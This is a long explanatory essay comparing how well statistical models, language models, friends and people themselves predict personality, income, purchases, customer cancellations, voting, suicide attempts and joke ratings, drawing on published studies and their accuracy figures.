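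A model trained to copy questionnaire scores could predict some things better than the scores themselves. One reason is that its estimates may contain less random error. A questionnaire captures a single sitting, with that day's mood and misreadings, while likes build up over years, and aggregating data should reduce this kind of error.

Another explanation is that likes reveal much more than personality, and some of that other information gets into the model's trait scores. In the 2013 study, likes predicted age far better than they predicted any trait. If younger people rate themselves as less conscientious, a model trained on likes would give low conscientiousness scores to anyone with a teenager's likes. Those scores might predict drug use well because young people use more drugs, even if they measured conscientiousness less accurately than the questionnaire. A 2021 review of this research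 is titled *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment: are we predicting the same thing?*

Facebook activity and network size, two of the four outcomes that the model predicted better than the questionnaire did, are also measures of what people do on Facebook, as likes are. In the 2013 study, likes predicted someone's number of Facebook friends with a correlation of 0.47 without any personality scores. A questionnaire about whether someone is talkative or tidy was likely to do worse at predicting such outcomes. The comparison on field of study has a similar weakness, since engineering students presumably like engineering pages.

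The model's advantage over self-ratings in predicting substance use is harder to dismiss. Many of the 13 outcomes came from users' own reports, and in the 2013 study, users reported their drinking, smoking and drug use in online surveys. That should favor self-ratings, because someone who wants to appear responsible can skew their answers to both the personality test and the survey in the same direction. The model still predicted substance use better, though leaked information about age could explain this.

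Even so, the users were never asked to predict the outcomes. The study tested how well trait scores from likes and from a questionnaire each predicted outcomes such as drinking and college major. A user's own answer to "Do you smoke?" would have predicted smoking better than either score. The result on these four outcomes therefore supports the claim that, for some purposes, a personality score computed from likes is more useful than one from a questionnaire. It is not evidence that the model could reveal anything about users' lives that they did not know.

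### Later estimates of accuracy

Many researchers have since tried to predict personality from digital traces, and several meta-analyses have pooled their results. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) covered social media in general, while *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) covered only Facebook. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) covered phone records such as calls, app use and location. *Digital data and personality* (2024) combined 42 computer prediction studies.

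| Meta-analysis | Data | Correlation with self-reported traits |
|---|---|---|
| Azucar and colleagues, 2018 | Social media | 0.29 (agreeableness) to 0.40 (extraversion) |
| Marengo and Montag, 2020 | Facebook | 0.34 on average |
| Marengo and colleagues, 2023 | Smartphones | 0.35 for extraversion, 0.23 to 0.25 for the rest |
| *Digital data and personality*, 2024 | Many kinds of digital data | 0.30 on average |

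All of these correlations are well below 0.56. At a correlation of 0.30, a model places about 60 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. Marengo and Montag concluded that the predictions were not good enough to assess individuals, though they might be useful for groups. An advertiser, for example, can profit from a list with somewhat more extraverts than average, even if many of the people on it are not extraverts.

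Marengo and Montag also list lower figures for the 2015 study, ranging from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.51 for openness and averaging 0.43, in a sample of 1,919 users. The study is still among the more accurate of those that tested their models on new people, but its lead over other studies is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

If anything, the pooled figures are probably too high. When a study had tried several models for a trait, Marengo and Montag used only the best one. Their highest correlations, between 0.68 and 0.77, come from two studies of 250 and 537 people that did not test their models on anyone new. In the smartphone meta-analysis, when a study reported only how single phone measures correlated with a trait, Marengo and colleagues used the strongest correlation and ignored its sign to estimate what a model with all the measures might achieve. This makes chance findings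 look like accuracy. A larger study by Stachl and colleagues (2020) built a full model using data from 624 volunteers' phones and reached a median correlation of 0.37.

Of the 23 Facebook studies that Marengo and Montag found, 17 used data from myPersonality, so agreement among the studies is weak evidence that the method would work on other platforms or in other decades.

The 2024 meta-analysis also pooled studies in which humans judged personality, and its results appear to reverse the finding that computers are more accurate than people. The human ratings correlated with self-reports at between 0.38 (neuroticism) and 0.57 (openness), compared with 0.30 for the computers. The comparison is indirect because the humans and the computers judged different people from different material, so Youyou and colleagues' study remains the better test of whether a model with many likes can judge personality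 more accurately than a friend. But a typical computer prediction in the literature is no better than a typical human one, and may well be worse.

Individual likes are only weakly related to personality, which helps explain why predictions based on them have limited accuracy. In *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, Marengo and Settanni (2024) sorted ten years of page likes from 601 Italian Facebook users into 20 topics. The strongest correlation between any topic and any trait was about 0.15 in absolute value. Extraverts liked more nightclubs and restaurants, open people liked more artists and theaters, and conscientious people liked fewer pages of almost every kind. No topic had an average correlation as large as 0.10 with agreeableness or emotional stability. The links were small but mostly stable over the decade, so a model that combines many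 of them predicts better than any one alone, but adding more soon provides little new information.

### Predicting income

Income is a useful comparison with personality because it has a definite value. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) asked Americans what they had earned in 2014 before tax and, with their permission, collected their likes and status updates. The final sample of 2,623 people left out another 1,580 who had too few likes or had written too little for the models to be informative.

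The method was similar to the 2013 study's, but added a second table recording how often each person used each word and short phrase. The researchers learned the dimensions from the much larger myPersonality sample, then fit the income model on their own participants. They used a penalty that shrinks weights without necessarily removing any, and tested the model on held-out people.

Likes alone predicted income with a correlation of 0.27, status updates with 0.41, and the two together with 0.43. These predictions used an average of 822 likes and 18,000 words of posts per person. A model that used only age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and the average income in the person's zip code did about as well, at 0.42. Education alone, at 0.30, did better than likes alone. The Facebook data did add some information, since combining it with these six variables and a short personality test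 raised the correlation to 0.49, but about three quarters of the variation in income remained unexplained.

This model doesn't know people's income better than they do. The researchers checked its estimates against the incomes people reported, so any error in those reports would count against the model. The study matters because it shows what a stranger can learn about something people prefer to keep private. Matz and colleagues point out that an employer could use such an estimate in a salary negotiation, and that a lender could use it to find people desperate enough to take an expensive loan.

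People already know most of the attributes predicted in the 2013 study, such as their age, religion and sexual orientation, so a model that infers these correctly threatens their privacy but can't improve on their self-knowledge. It makes sense to ask whether the model is more accurate than the person only for traits people can be wrong about, such as conscientiousness or intelligence.

### Language models as judges of personality

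A model based on Facebook likes must be trained on data from thousands of people who have also taken a personality test. Large language models, which learn from general text, can attempt the task without such training, an approach called zero-shot inference. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz sampled 1,000 myPersonality users who had taken the 100-item test and gave ChatGPT the latest 200 status updates from each. Its trait scores correlated with the users' own at about 0.29 on average. Models that other researchers had trained specifically on myPersonality users' language had reached 0.31 to 0.43, depending on the trait. ChatGPT was less accurate, but close for a model not trained on the task.

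Models seem to be poor at judging when their personality predictions are right. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani told ChatGPT to score the personality traits of a text's author and, in some versions, to add a confidence rating from 0 to 1. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), the scores correlated with the real ones at about 0.25 to 0.40, but the confidence ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, so a user cannot rely on them to separate good predictions from bad ones.

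Spoken interviews have given much weaker results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which American adults described recent emotional and social experiences. In the same session, 518 of the participants also took a 10-question Big Five test. Three language models read the transcripts and rated each person from 1 to 5 on every trait. The highest correlation with the test scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model got above 0.15 on any other trait. When the models predicted answers to individual questions, their predictions for "outgoing, sociable" correlated negatively with people's own answers.

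The models' ratings were nevertheless very stable. When the researchers ran one model three times on the same transcripts, agreement between its trait scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. A user who checked the model by asking again would get much the same answer and might trust it for that reason, though it had little to do with how the person described themselves.

Telling the models to reason step by step before answering did not improve their correlations. Most correlations were below 0.06 when the models were given only about 100 words or word fragments. With 1,000, correlations rose to about 0.2 for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but full transcripts did no better. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, also fit regressions to numerical summaries of interview transcripts. Every correlation in that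 study was below 0.26.

These studies may understate what language models can do. Zhu, Jin and Coifman used small or inexpensive models and a very short questionnaire, and they stripped punctuation and trimmed repeated and filler words from the transcripts, which may have removed some useful cues. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot played different roles in conversations with people. When it was told to assess their personality, its estimates correlated with self-reports at about 0.44 to 0.45, and it did worst when it acted as an ordinary assistant. This suggests that accuracy depends in good part on asking the right questions.

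More recent models have done better. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) recorded people either saying whatever came to mind or keeping daily video diaries, then had seven commercial language models answer personality questions as each person would. The models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings typically do, or better, and about as well as scores from models trained for the purpose. Averaging the scores of all seven models gave the best agreement, just as averaging several friends' ratings does.

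The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but later acknowledges that the study did not test the models against the judgments of friends or family. The researchers instead compared their correlations with figures from other studies, which had different judges and participants. The study had only a little over 160 participants. Like the Facebook study, it mostly measured how well the models reproduced self-ratings, so it has the same limit. However, the models' scores also predicted daily emotions, stress, social behavior and whether people had a mental health diagnosis.

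Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) used the diaries of 108 of these participants to look for signs of mental illness (*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*). Each day for about two weeks, participants talked for a minute about the day's most significant event. Six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, read the transcripts and rated each person on five kinds of problem, such as negative emotion and impulsiveness. The average rating correlated with people's daily self-reports at 0.42. The average participant spoke about 1,800 words in all, roughly a tenth of what the average person in the income study had written on Facebook.

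The models did better at ranking people than at following one person from day to day, where the correlation was 0.28. The 0.42 is not strictly comparable with the 0.25 from the interviews, because it comes from a statistical model that allows for random daily variation in both measures, which tends to raise correlations. But the researchers could compare the models' ratings with interviews that trainee clinical psychologists had conducted beforehand, as well as with the participants' own questionnaires. Each of the models' five ratings was related to what the interviewers found. Interviewers still depend on what people tell them, but they can discount some of it.

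People who use chatbots supply this kind of text without being asked. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, studied real ChatGPT histories. According to Euronews' *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026), 668 American and British users shared more than 62,000 chats, and a model trained on them identified traits with up to 61% accuracy. If the model was sorting people into two equal halves, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.34, the same as the average for Facebook. Euronews reports that the model was particularly good at identifying agreeableness and emotional stability, two traits that likes predict poorly. Perhaps people show how patient or worried they are more clearly when asking for help than when choosing which bands to like.

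Accuracy has not risen steadily since 2013. The pooled correlations for likes, posts and phone data lie between about 0.2 and 0.4 and show no upward trend. Zero-shot language models began inside that range, did much worse on interviews, and reached or passed its upper end in the 2026 diary studies. This looks like progress, since newer models predict traits from small amounts of ordinary speech about as well as older ones did from years of Facebook data. However, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that the more researchers customized a model to the task, the better it agreed with self-reports, and that zero-shot models did worst. The biggest change so far is in cost, because a company can now estimate someone's traits with only some of their words and access to a commercial model, without a research sample of its own.

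Progress has been slower on whether models can beat self-ratings. According to the University of Michigan, it is unknown whether AI could outperform self-reports in predicting outcomes such as relationships, education, health or career success. The closest evidence comes from hiring. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* describes a chatbot that interviewed people about their past behavior and then scored their answers for personality. Adding scores from language models to the standard questionnaire somewhat improved predictions of work outcomes. This suggests that people's answers contained information their self-ratings had missed, though it doesn't show that the scores alone predicted better than the questionnaire.

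## Records against stated intentions: purchases, cancellations, votes and medical crises

Behavior allows a cleaner test than personality does, because stores, phone companies and election offices record what people did regardless of what they said beforehand. Researchers can ask people what they intend to do, forecast their behavior from earlier records, and see which prediction was closer.

Even this test is flawed, because researchers often learn what people did by asking them again, and official records have gaps. Asking people about a plan may also change it. *Walking the walk?*, a paper about experiments in which young people pledged to vote, describes theories that people who predict they will vote become more likely to do so, though it calls the latest evidence mixed.

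### What a yes or no reveals

If everyone in a survey says they will have a job next October and only half of them do, the economist Charles Manski argues that the other half did not necessarily misjudge themselves. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski, 1989) considers the best possible case, in which people know exactly how likely they are to do something, given what they know now, but later events can still affect what they do. When a survey allows only "yes" or "no", their best answer is "yes" if that probability is above one half and "no" if it is below.

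A "yes" therefore shows only that the probability is above one half. If everyone has a 51% chance of working, all of them will correctly answer "yes", and 49% will not be working.

The same reasoning limits how far behavior can differ from stated intentions. Among people who say "yes", between half and all will act. Among people who say "no", between none and half will. If a share q of the group says "yes", the share who act must therefore lie between

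q/2 and q/2 + 1/2.

This range is always 50 percentage points wide, so intentions alone are a loose guide even when people have perfect self-knowledge.

Some of Dunning's results fall within the limits. When 90% of students predicted that they would vote, any turnout from 45% to 95%, including the actual 61%, was compatible with perfect self-knowledge. Of the students who predicted whether they would buy a daffodil for charity, 83% said "yes" and 43% bought one, which is just inside the limits. A student who thought everyone, including themselves, had a 56% chance of buying would answer "yes" for themselves and "56%" for the others without believing that they were an exception. In the jigsaw experiment, however, about 90% said they would help when two other people were present, and 23% did, which is far below the minimum of 45%.

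Manski tested the limits on American students who had finished high school in 1972. In the fall of 1973, they reported what they expected to be doing in October 1974, and a year later they reported what they were doing. Of the men who expected to be working, 80% were, as were 42% of those who did not expect to be, and both figures are within the limits. But of the men and women who expected to be taking vocational or technical courses, only 15 or 16% were. Surveys about having children also gave mixed results. Of the women who said in 1970 that they intended to have more children, 66% had one within five years. Of those who said they would have their next child within two years, only 41% did.

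An event that affects everyone, such as a recession, could push behavior outside the limits even if each person's estimate was right beforehand. Manski could not think of an obvious event of this kind for the vocational courses and declined to guess at other explanations.

Manski's remedy is to ask people for a probability instead of a "yes" or "no". Suppose customers' chances of buying a product range evenly from 0 to 100%, and each customer knows their own chance and says "yes" if it is above 50%. Then 75% of those who say "yes" will buy, as will 25% of those who say "no". Their answers have an AUC of 0.75, counting ties as half correct. If they stated their exact chances instead, the AUC would be 0.83. A model that gives a probability for each customer could therefore outperform their yes-or-no answers without having any information they lack.

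### Purchases

Marketing managers rely heavily on what customers say they will do. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) cites research in which between 70 and 90% of market research firms' clients said they regularly used purchase intentions. A typical survey asks how likely someone is to buy a product within a given number of months, with five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy".

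Researchers have known since at least the 1950s that people's stated plans to buy correlate with their purchases but are far from perfect predictors. Someone who plans to replace their car may lose their job, or the new model may arrive late. Someone with no plans may wreck their old car. Morwitz reports that people with a plan fail to buy at a higher rate than people without one end up buying. Yet in many studies, most purchases came from people who had said they had no plan to buy. Both can be true because people without a plan far outnumber those with one. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 plan to buy a car and half of them do, while 5% of the other 950 also buy one. The planners are ten times as likely to buy, but they make only 25 of the purchases, while the others make about 48.

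In the 1960s, the economist F. Thomas Juster concluded that nobody had shown that buying intentions could consistently predict purchases of durable goods. In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, he traced much of the problem to surveys that asked whether people "plan", "intend" or "expect" to buy. He proposed asking people instead to rate their probability of buying on an 11-point scale. Fewer people answer zero on this scale than answer "no" to a question about plans, because someone with no plan to buy a car may know that their old one could break down. Day and colleagues concluded in 1991, partly from two New Zealand studies, that the scale predicts purchases substantially better than other intention questions.

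In *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) tested whether stated purchase intentions improve forecasts based on past sales. They used surveys about cars in France and the United States and about wireless phone service in the United States. For cars, their benchmark assumed that sales would stay the same as in the previous period. For phone service, which was growing, they added half of the past growth rate.

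They did not take intentions at face value, but used earlier surveys to work out how much the answers were worth. The simplest of their four methods subtracts last year's error:

share who will buy = this year's average intention − last year's bias

If the average stated chance of buying was 28% last year and 20% of people bought, the bias was 8 points, so an average of 30% this year gives a forecast of 22%. Another method groups people by their answer, such as "yes, certainly", calculates what share of each group bought last time, and applies these rates to the current groups. Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the forecasts from the different methods.

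| Survey | Time ahead | Error of the averaged intentions forecast (1.00 = assuming no change) |
|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1987–89 | 6 months | 0.57 |
| US cars, 1961–65 | 12 months | 0.67 |
| French cars, 1978–87 | 14 months | 0.74 |
| US wireless service, 1993–96 | 2 to 12 months | 0.59 to 0.74 |

The averaged forecasts had about a third less error than the benchmark. In France, where about 20% of the sample bought a car in a typical year, they cut the error in the predicted number of buyers from about 3.3% to 2.3%. The intentions methods did better in every set of forecasts, but the sets were small, with only three forecasts for American cars in the late 1980s.

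The one earlier study found the opposite. Lee, Elango and Schnaars (1997) used a large American survey of plans to buy cars and houses, and found that past sales gave better forecasts than intentions did. Armstrong and colleagues applied each study's method to the other's data, and the result for each data set stayed the same. They suspect the difference arose because the earlier survey offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers, and because the sales figures came from national statistics rather than from the people surveyed.

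These studies forecast total sales, so they provide little evidence about individuals. If one person buys a car unexpectedly and another drops a plan to buy one, the two errors cancel in the total. The forecasts also needed past purchases to correct the stated intentions. This supports using statements and records together, but does not show that people know their future purchases better than a model would. Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, point out that intentions are often systematically biased and change over time. A company predicting one customer's purchases would face both problems.

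How well intentions predict purchases depends on the circumstances, which are the subject of *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997). Morwitz's later review covers the type of product, the person's experience with it, the wording of the question, and the time between the question and the purchase. Kalwani and Silk found in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* (1982) that purchases of durable goods rose in a straight line with stated intentions. For branded packaged goods, the relationship changed at a threshold, so a correction to stated intentions that works for refrigerators may not work for breakfast cereal.

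### Cancellations

Companies with subscribers try to predict "churn", the loss of customers who cancel or switch to a rival. Churn models commonly use how recently and how often someone has bought or used the service. These need to be read together because the same gap is stronger evidence that a frequent customer has left. For example, suppose one customer visits a shop about once a week and another about once every four weeks, both at random times, and neither has visited for 28 days. If they are still customers, the probability of a gap that long is about 2% (e⁻⁴) for the weekly visitor and about 37% (e⁻¹) for the other. If the shop put the chance that each had already left at 5% when the gap began, Bayes' rule raises it to about 74% for the weekly visitor and about 13% for the other.

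Complaints are also useful for prediction, though a complaint is partly a statement. A customer who has complained three times about dropped calls has told the company something about their intentions without being asked.

In *Churn Reduction in the Wireless Industry*, Mozer, Wolniewicz and colleagues built models to predict which customers would leave, using the records of nearly 47,000 American subscribers. These covered usage, billing, credit, the original application and complaints. At the time, American wireless companies were losing 2 to 3% of their customers each month and spending an average of $400 to acquire each new one.

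Because few customers leave in any month, even a useful model is wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers and 2%, or 2,000, leave each month. The model flags the 10,000 it ranks most likely to leave, and 6% of them do, three times the average rate. It catches 600 of the 2,000 leavers and wrongly flags 9,400 people who stay. It is still useful, because 10,000 customers chosen at random would include only about 200 who leave.

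*Predictive Churn Models Can Improve Retention Efforts*, an article in the trade magazine RCR Wireless, assumes a much better model in its example of an imaginary company that loses 1.8% of its subscribers a month and can contact 15,000 of them. Of the 15,000 people on the model's list, 4,050 will leave. That is 27%, fifteen times the average rate, but the other 10,950 will stay.

If Manski's argument is right, asking customers a yes-or-no question about whether they will leave next month would work badly. A customer with a 6% or even a 27% chance of leaving should say "no", because that is the best guess and usually right. But that answer would not help the company find the 600 or the 4,050. A model can be useful here without knowing any customer better than the customer does, because the company needs to rank customers by their chance of leaving, and yes-or-no answers don't provide that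 ranking.

A survey about plans to cancel would probably identify different people than usage records would. Someone who has already signed up with a rival or is about to move abroad would say they plan to leave, though their records might look normal. Someone who is slowly losing interest might say they plan to stay, even as their usage falls week by week. Some answers might also be dishonest, since a customer who threatens to leave may be hoping for a discount.

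No published study appears to compare a churn model's predictions with the same customers' own stated plans, so the claim that companies know who will leave before the customers do is untested. Researchers have used field experiments to study the separate question of whether a company can persuade the flagged customers to stay.

### Votes

American states publish records of who voted in each election, though not whom they voted for. Pew Research Center's *Can Likely Voter Models Be Improved?* (2016) used these records to check the answers of 2,424 people who said they were registered to vote. Pew interviewed them in September 2014, before that year's US House elections, and again afterwards, then looked each of them up in a national voter file, which combines the states' records.

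According to the file, 63% of them voted. Their stated intentions were informative but too optimistic.

| Answer in September 2014 | Share of registered voters | Share of these who voted |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely will vote | 70% | 77% |
| Probably will vote | 20% | 36% |
| Probably will not vote | 7% | 13% |
| Definitely will not vote | 2% | 15% |

Fewer than half of the people who said they would "probably" vote did so, which puts them outside Manski's limits. Pew also asked people to rate their chance of voting from 1 to 10. Only 34% of those who chose 7 or 8 voted, and 27% of those who chose 5 or 6. Asking for a number, as Manski recommends, gave more detailed answers, but the numbers were much too high. A pollster could correct them using turnout rates from an earlier election, as Armstrong and colleagues did with purchases.

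We can compare how well past records and stated intentions identified who would vote by calculating a rough AUC for each measure on its own from Pew's published percentages.

| Measure | Approximate AUC for voting in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Stated likelihood of voting (the four answers above) | 0.72 |
| Own chance of voting, from 1 to 10 | 0.70 |
| Own account of how often they vote | 0.74 |
| Official record of voting in 2012 | 0.70 |
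| Official record of voting in 2010 | 0.75 |

The differences are small, and because the percentages are rounded, a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 means little. Knowing whether someone voted four years earlier is about as useful as asking them, a few weeks before the election, whether they will vote. The 2010 record probably did better than the more recent one because 2010 was also a midterm year. Many people vote only in presidential elections, so a vote in 2012 is weaker evidence that someone will vote in a midterm. People's accounts of how often they vote predicted turnout at least as well as their intentions did, which fits Buehler and colleagues' finding that people neglect their own past when they make plans.

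Official records avoid the exaggeration in people's own reports. In the survey, 87% said they had voted in 2012, but the records showed a vote for only 78%. After the 2014 election, 75% said they had voted, compared with 63% in the records.

Some of that last gap may come from errors in the file, which would make people look worse at predicting themselves than they are. Some researchers blame most of the gap on failures to match people with their records. By one estimate, commercial voter files miss at least 11% of American adults. Others, including Pew, think misreporting is the bigger problem. Pew found that people who claimed to have voted but had no record of it had moved more recently than other voters, which makes them both easier for the file to miss and less likely to have voted.

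Pew mainly wanted to improve election forecasts. Democrats led by 4 points among all the registered voters it interviewed in September, but Republicans led by 3 among the interviewees who went on to vote, so a perfect method for identifying future voters would have shown a Republican lead of 3. Pew tested several methods, with and without official records of voting in 2010 and 2012. The simplest was the Perry-Gallup index, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s and gives people up to one point for each of seven questions about their interest, habits and intentions. The others used the same questions to fit either a logistic regression or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

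| Method | Survey questions only | With official voting records |
|---|---|---|
| Perry-Gallup index, top 60% of people | Tie | Republicans +1 |
| Logistic regression, top 60% of people | Democrats +2 | Republicans +2 |
| Logistic regression, everyone weighted by their chance of voting | Democrats +2 | Tie |
| Random forest, everyone weighted by their chance of voting | Republicans +1 | Republicans +3 |

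Adding the records moved all four forecasts closer to the actual result, and Pew Research Center concluded that past votes improved the forecasts more than anything else it tried. But the records did not help in another version of the random forest, where they produced a forecast that was too Republican. Pew had also fitted the regressions and random forests to turnout in the election they were forecasting, which no pollster can do before an election. The test also covered only one midterm election, which had unusually low turnout.

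A stranger's impression can also improve on a stated intention. Rogers (2016), *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, reports two studies in which campaign callers asked people whether they would vote and then rated how likely they were to do it. Most of the people who said they would vote did not. In the first study, with 4,463 participants, people who said they would vote and were rated "100% likely" to do so were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely. The second study, with 3,064 participants, found the same pattern and attributed the callers' accuracy to nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception.

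This suggests that some of the people who said "yes" had doubts that the question gave them no way to express, and that others knew they probably would not vote. The second group's answers don't show a lack of self-knowledge, because people who think they ought to vote may not want to tell someone else that they won't. The callers knew nothing about these people's pasts, so what they added must have come from the conversation.

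Asking people was enough to predict which party they would support, without any records. In Pew's survey, 94% of those who favored a Republican in September kept to their choice, as did 93% of those who favored a Democrat. Psychologists have proposed that "implicit attitudes", which they usually infer from how quickly people pair words or images, could reveal what undecided voters will do. *Do Implicit Attitudes Predict Actual Voting Behavior Particularly for Undecided Voters?* tested this in real elections and found that voters' stated attitudes predicted their votes better than implicit attitudes did, including among undecided voters.

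### Medical crises

Predictions of suicide attempts offer a rare comparison of patients' own reports, professional judgment and health records. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, studied 1,818 adults who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital with psychiatric problems. Each patient spent about 25 minutes on a tablet questionnaire that included two short reaction-time tests. The patient's clinician rated the likelihood of an attempt within one month and within six months. A separate algorithm calculated a risk score from the patient's earlier health records.

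The researchers fitted models to 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%. After adjusting for patients who dropped out, they estimated that 12.9% made an attempt within one month and 22.0% within six.

| Information used | AUC at one month | AUC at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Clinician and records | 0.75 | 0.67 |
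| Patient's questionnaire | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Questionnaire and clinician | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Questionnaire and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The standard errors are 0.03 to 0.05, so the one-month figures for the questionnaire and the records are too close to tell apart. At six months the questionnaire predicted clearly better than the records or the clinicians, and adding other information to it improved the predictions very little.

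This result supports the value of what people say about themselves, but not of self-prediction. The patients described their symptoms, history and circumstances, and a statistical model turned their answers into a forecast. Patients know things about their lives that are not in any medical record, while the model was fitted to the outcomes of hundreds of other patients who gave similar answers, so neither would have done as well alone. The study did not compare the model with the patients' own forecasts.

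Two features of the study favor the questionnaire. Researchers counted an attempt if it appeared in medical records or the patient reported it in a follow-up survey, and patients who are open in one survey may be open in the next. Clinicians had to estimate the likelihood of an attempt if the patient went untreated, but patients could receive treatment, which would make a good estimate look wrong. At least about a third of patients missed each follow-up survey, and the adjustment for this may be imperfect.

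Nock and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the clinicians' results. The clinicians could look at the same health records as the algorithm, but nobody in a busy emergency department can weigh years of entries precisely. Earlier research also suggests that people are often more willing to disclose sensitive information to a computer than to a clinician. A shorter questionnaire may be enough, since a model using the records and only 20 survey items did as well at one month as one using the records and all the items.

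As with cancellations, most of the people the model put at high risk did not have the predicted outcome. At one month, the riskiest group, about 29% of the patients, accounted for 65% of the suicide attempts, but only 31% of that group made one. That share is still far higher than in many earlier models, where it was often below 1%. Much of the difference arises because attempts were much more common among these patients, who had come to a hospital in distress, than in the general population. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* tested the records-only method on more than 3.7 million patients in five American health systems, and Nock and colleagues describe its accuracy there as good.

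### When records, statements or both do best

According to Armstrong and colleagues, intentions should predict well when the event is important to the respondent, who will make the decision, has a plan, can carry it out and reports it correctly, and when little is likely to change the plan in the meantime. Buying a car within the next year and choosing between two parties a few weeks before an election both meet most of these conditions. There may also be no relevant records for a product that nobody has bought before.

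Habits fail the second condition, because people often do habitual things without planning them. Ji and Wood (2007), in *Purchase and Consumption Habits*, followed people over time to see whether they bought fast food, watched the news on television and took the bus. People with established habits tended to repeat them whatever they said they intended, as Ji and Wood had predicted. Familiar surroundings can set off the behavior without a decision, so last month's bus journeys predict someone's travel better than a resolution to start cycling. Even a very simple model could use such records to predict habitual behavior better than people's stated intentions do.

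Records lose this advantage when circumstances change. If someone's office moves next week, their past bus journeys become a poor guide, and they are likely to know about the move before any model has data on it. Voting falls between cars and buses because it is partly habit but takes some planning. In Pew's figures, records and stated intentions predict it about equally well.

Combining stated intentions with behavioral records usually works best. *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (2002) also found that stated intentions, together with other information about customers, strongly predicted what they would buy. A second source adds less the more it overlaps with the first. If two predictors each correlate with an outcome at 0.5, their best combination correlates with it at 0.62 when their correlation with each other is 0.3, but at only 0.53 when it is 0.8.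 Intentions and records tend to go wrong for different reasons, since people overrate their resolve and records miss new plans. Combining them should therefore help more than adding a second question about intentions.

These studies lack the comparison that would best test whether models predict people better than people predict themselves. Researchers would ask people how likely they are to do something, correct the answers for the usual overconfidence, and compare them with predictions from a model that uses only the same people's records. Pew's data come close. One of its forecasts weighted people by a turnout score that came with the voter file and was calculated from past votes and other factors, not from their survey answers. The forecast showed a Republican lead of 4 points, one more than it should have. But Pew judged the score by the forecast for the whole electorate, not by how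 well it identified individual voters.

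## Tastes, enjoyment and what people want

Stores and election offices record what people do, but there is no such record of whether a shopper enjoyed a purchase. For tastes and feelings, the best criterion for judging a prediction is usually what the person says at the time. Researchers can still compare how well models, friends and the person predict that answer in advance.

### Predicting what someone will find funny

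In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested computers against people at predicting which jokes someone would like. They chose humor because people should have many advantages there. For example, a spouse presumably knows whether their partner laughs at puns.

Cass Sunstein describes one of the studies in a Valley News column. The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives who had come together. Each visitor read 12 jokes on a computer and rated how funny they were. Partners then swapped computers, saw each other's ratings of four randomly chosen jokes, and predicted each other's ratings of the other eight.

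The visitors predicted fairly well, but a computer system that worked from four ratings did much better. It had learned from 454 people's ratings of the same jokes. In several other comparisons, with thousands of people in total, the system was always more accurate than the human predictors, whether they were strangers, friends or family.

Systems of this kind use collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's ratings from those of many other people. In a simple version, the prediction for joke 9 from ratings of jokes 1 to 4 is

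m₉ + w₁(r₁ − m₁) + w₂(r₂ − m₂) + w₃(r₃ − m₃) + w₄(r₄ − m₄)

where each r is the person's rating, each m is the average rating of that joke, and each w is a weight that reflects how closely people's ratings of the two jokes go together. Suppose joke 9 is a pun that averages 5 out of 10. Someone rated joke 1, another pun, 3 points above its average and gave the other three jokes average ratings. If w₁ is 0.4, the prediction is 5 + 0.4 × 3, or 6.2.

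The averages alone may account for a good part of the computer's lead. A visitor guessing a spouse's rating did not know what hundreds of strangers thought of the joke, and people seem to agree about jokes more than one might expect. *Eigentaste*, a paper on collaborative filtering, describes an early system called GroupLens whose users agreed relatively closely about jokes in an online humor group, unlike users who rated recipes. But 75% of those jokes got the lowest possible rating, so the agreement may have been largely about which jokes weren't funny.

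The system had a lot of data about the jokes, but its information about each visitor came from that visitor's four ratings. Without them, it would have had to make the same predictions for everyone. The 454 people also included the museum visitors, which would have slightly inflated the system's measured accuracy unless the researchers left each visitor out when predicting that visitor's ratings.

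The study measured accuracy against the visitors' own ratings, so it is good evidence that pooled ratings can predict better than a friend, but not that they can predict better than the visitor.

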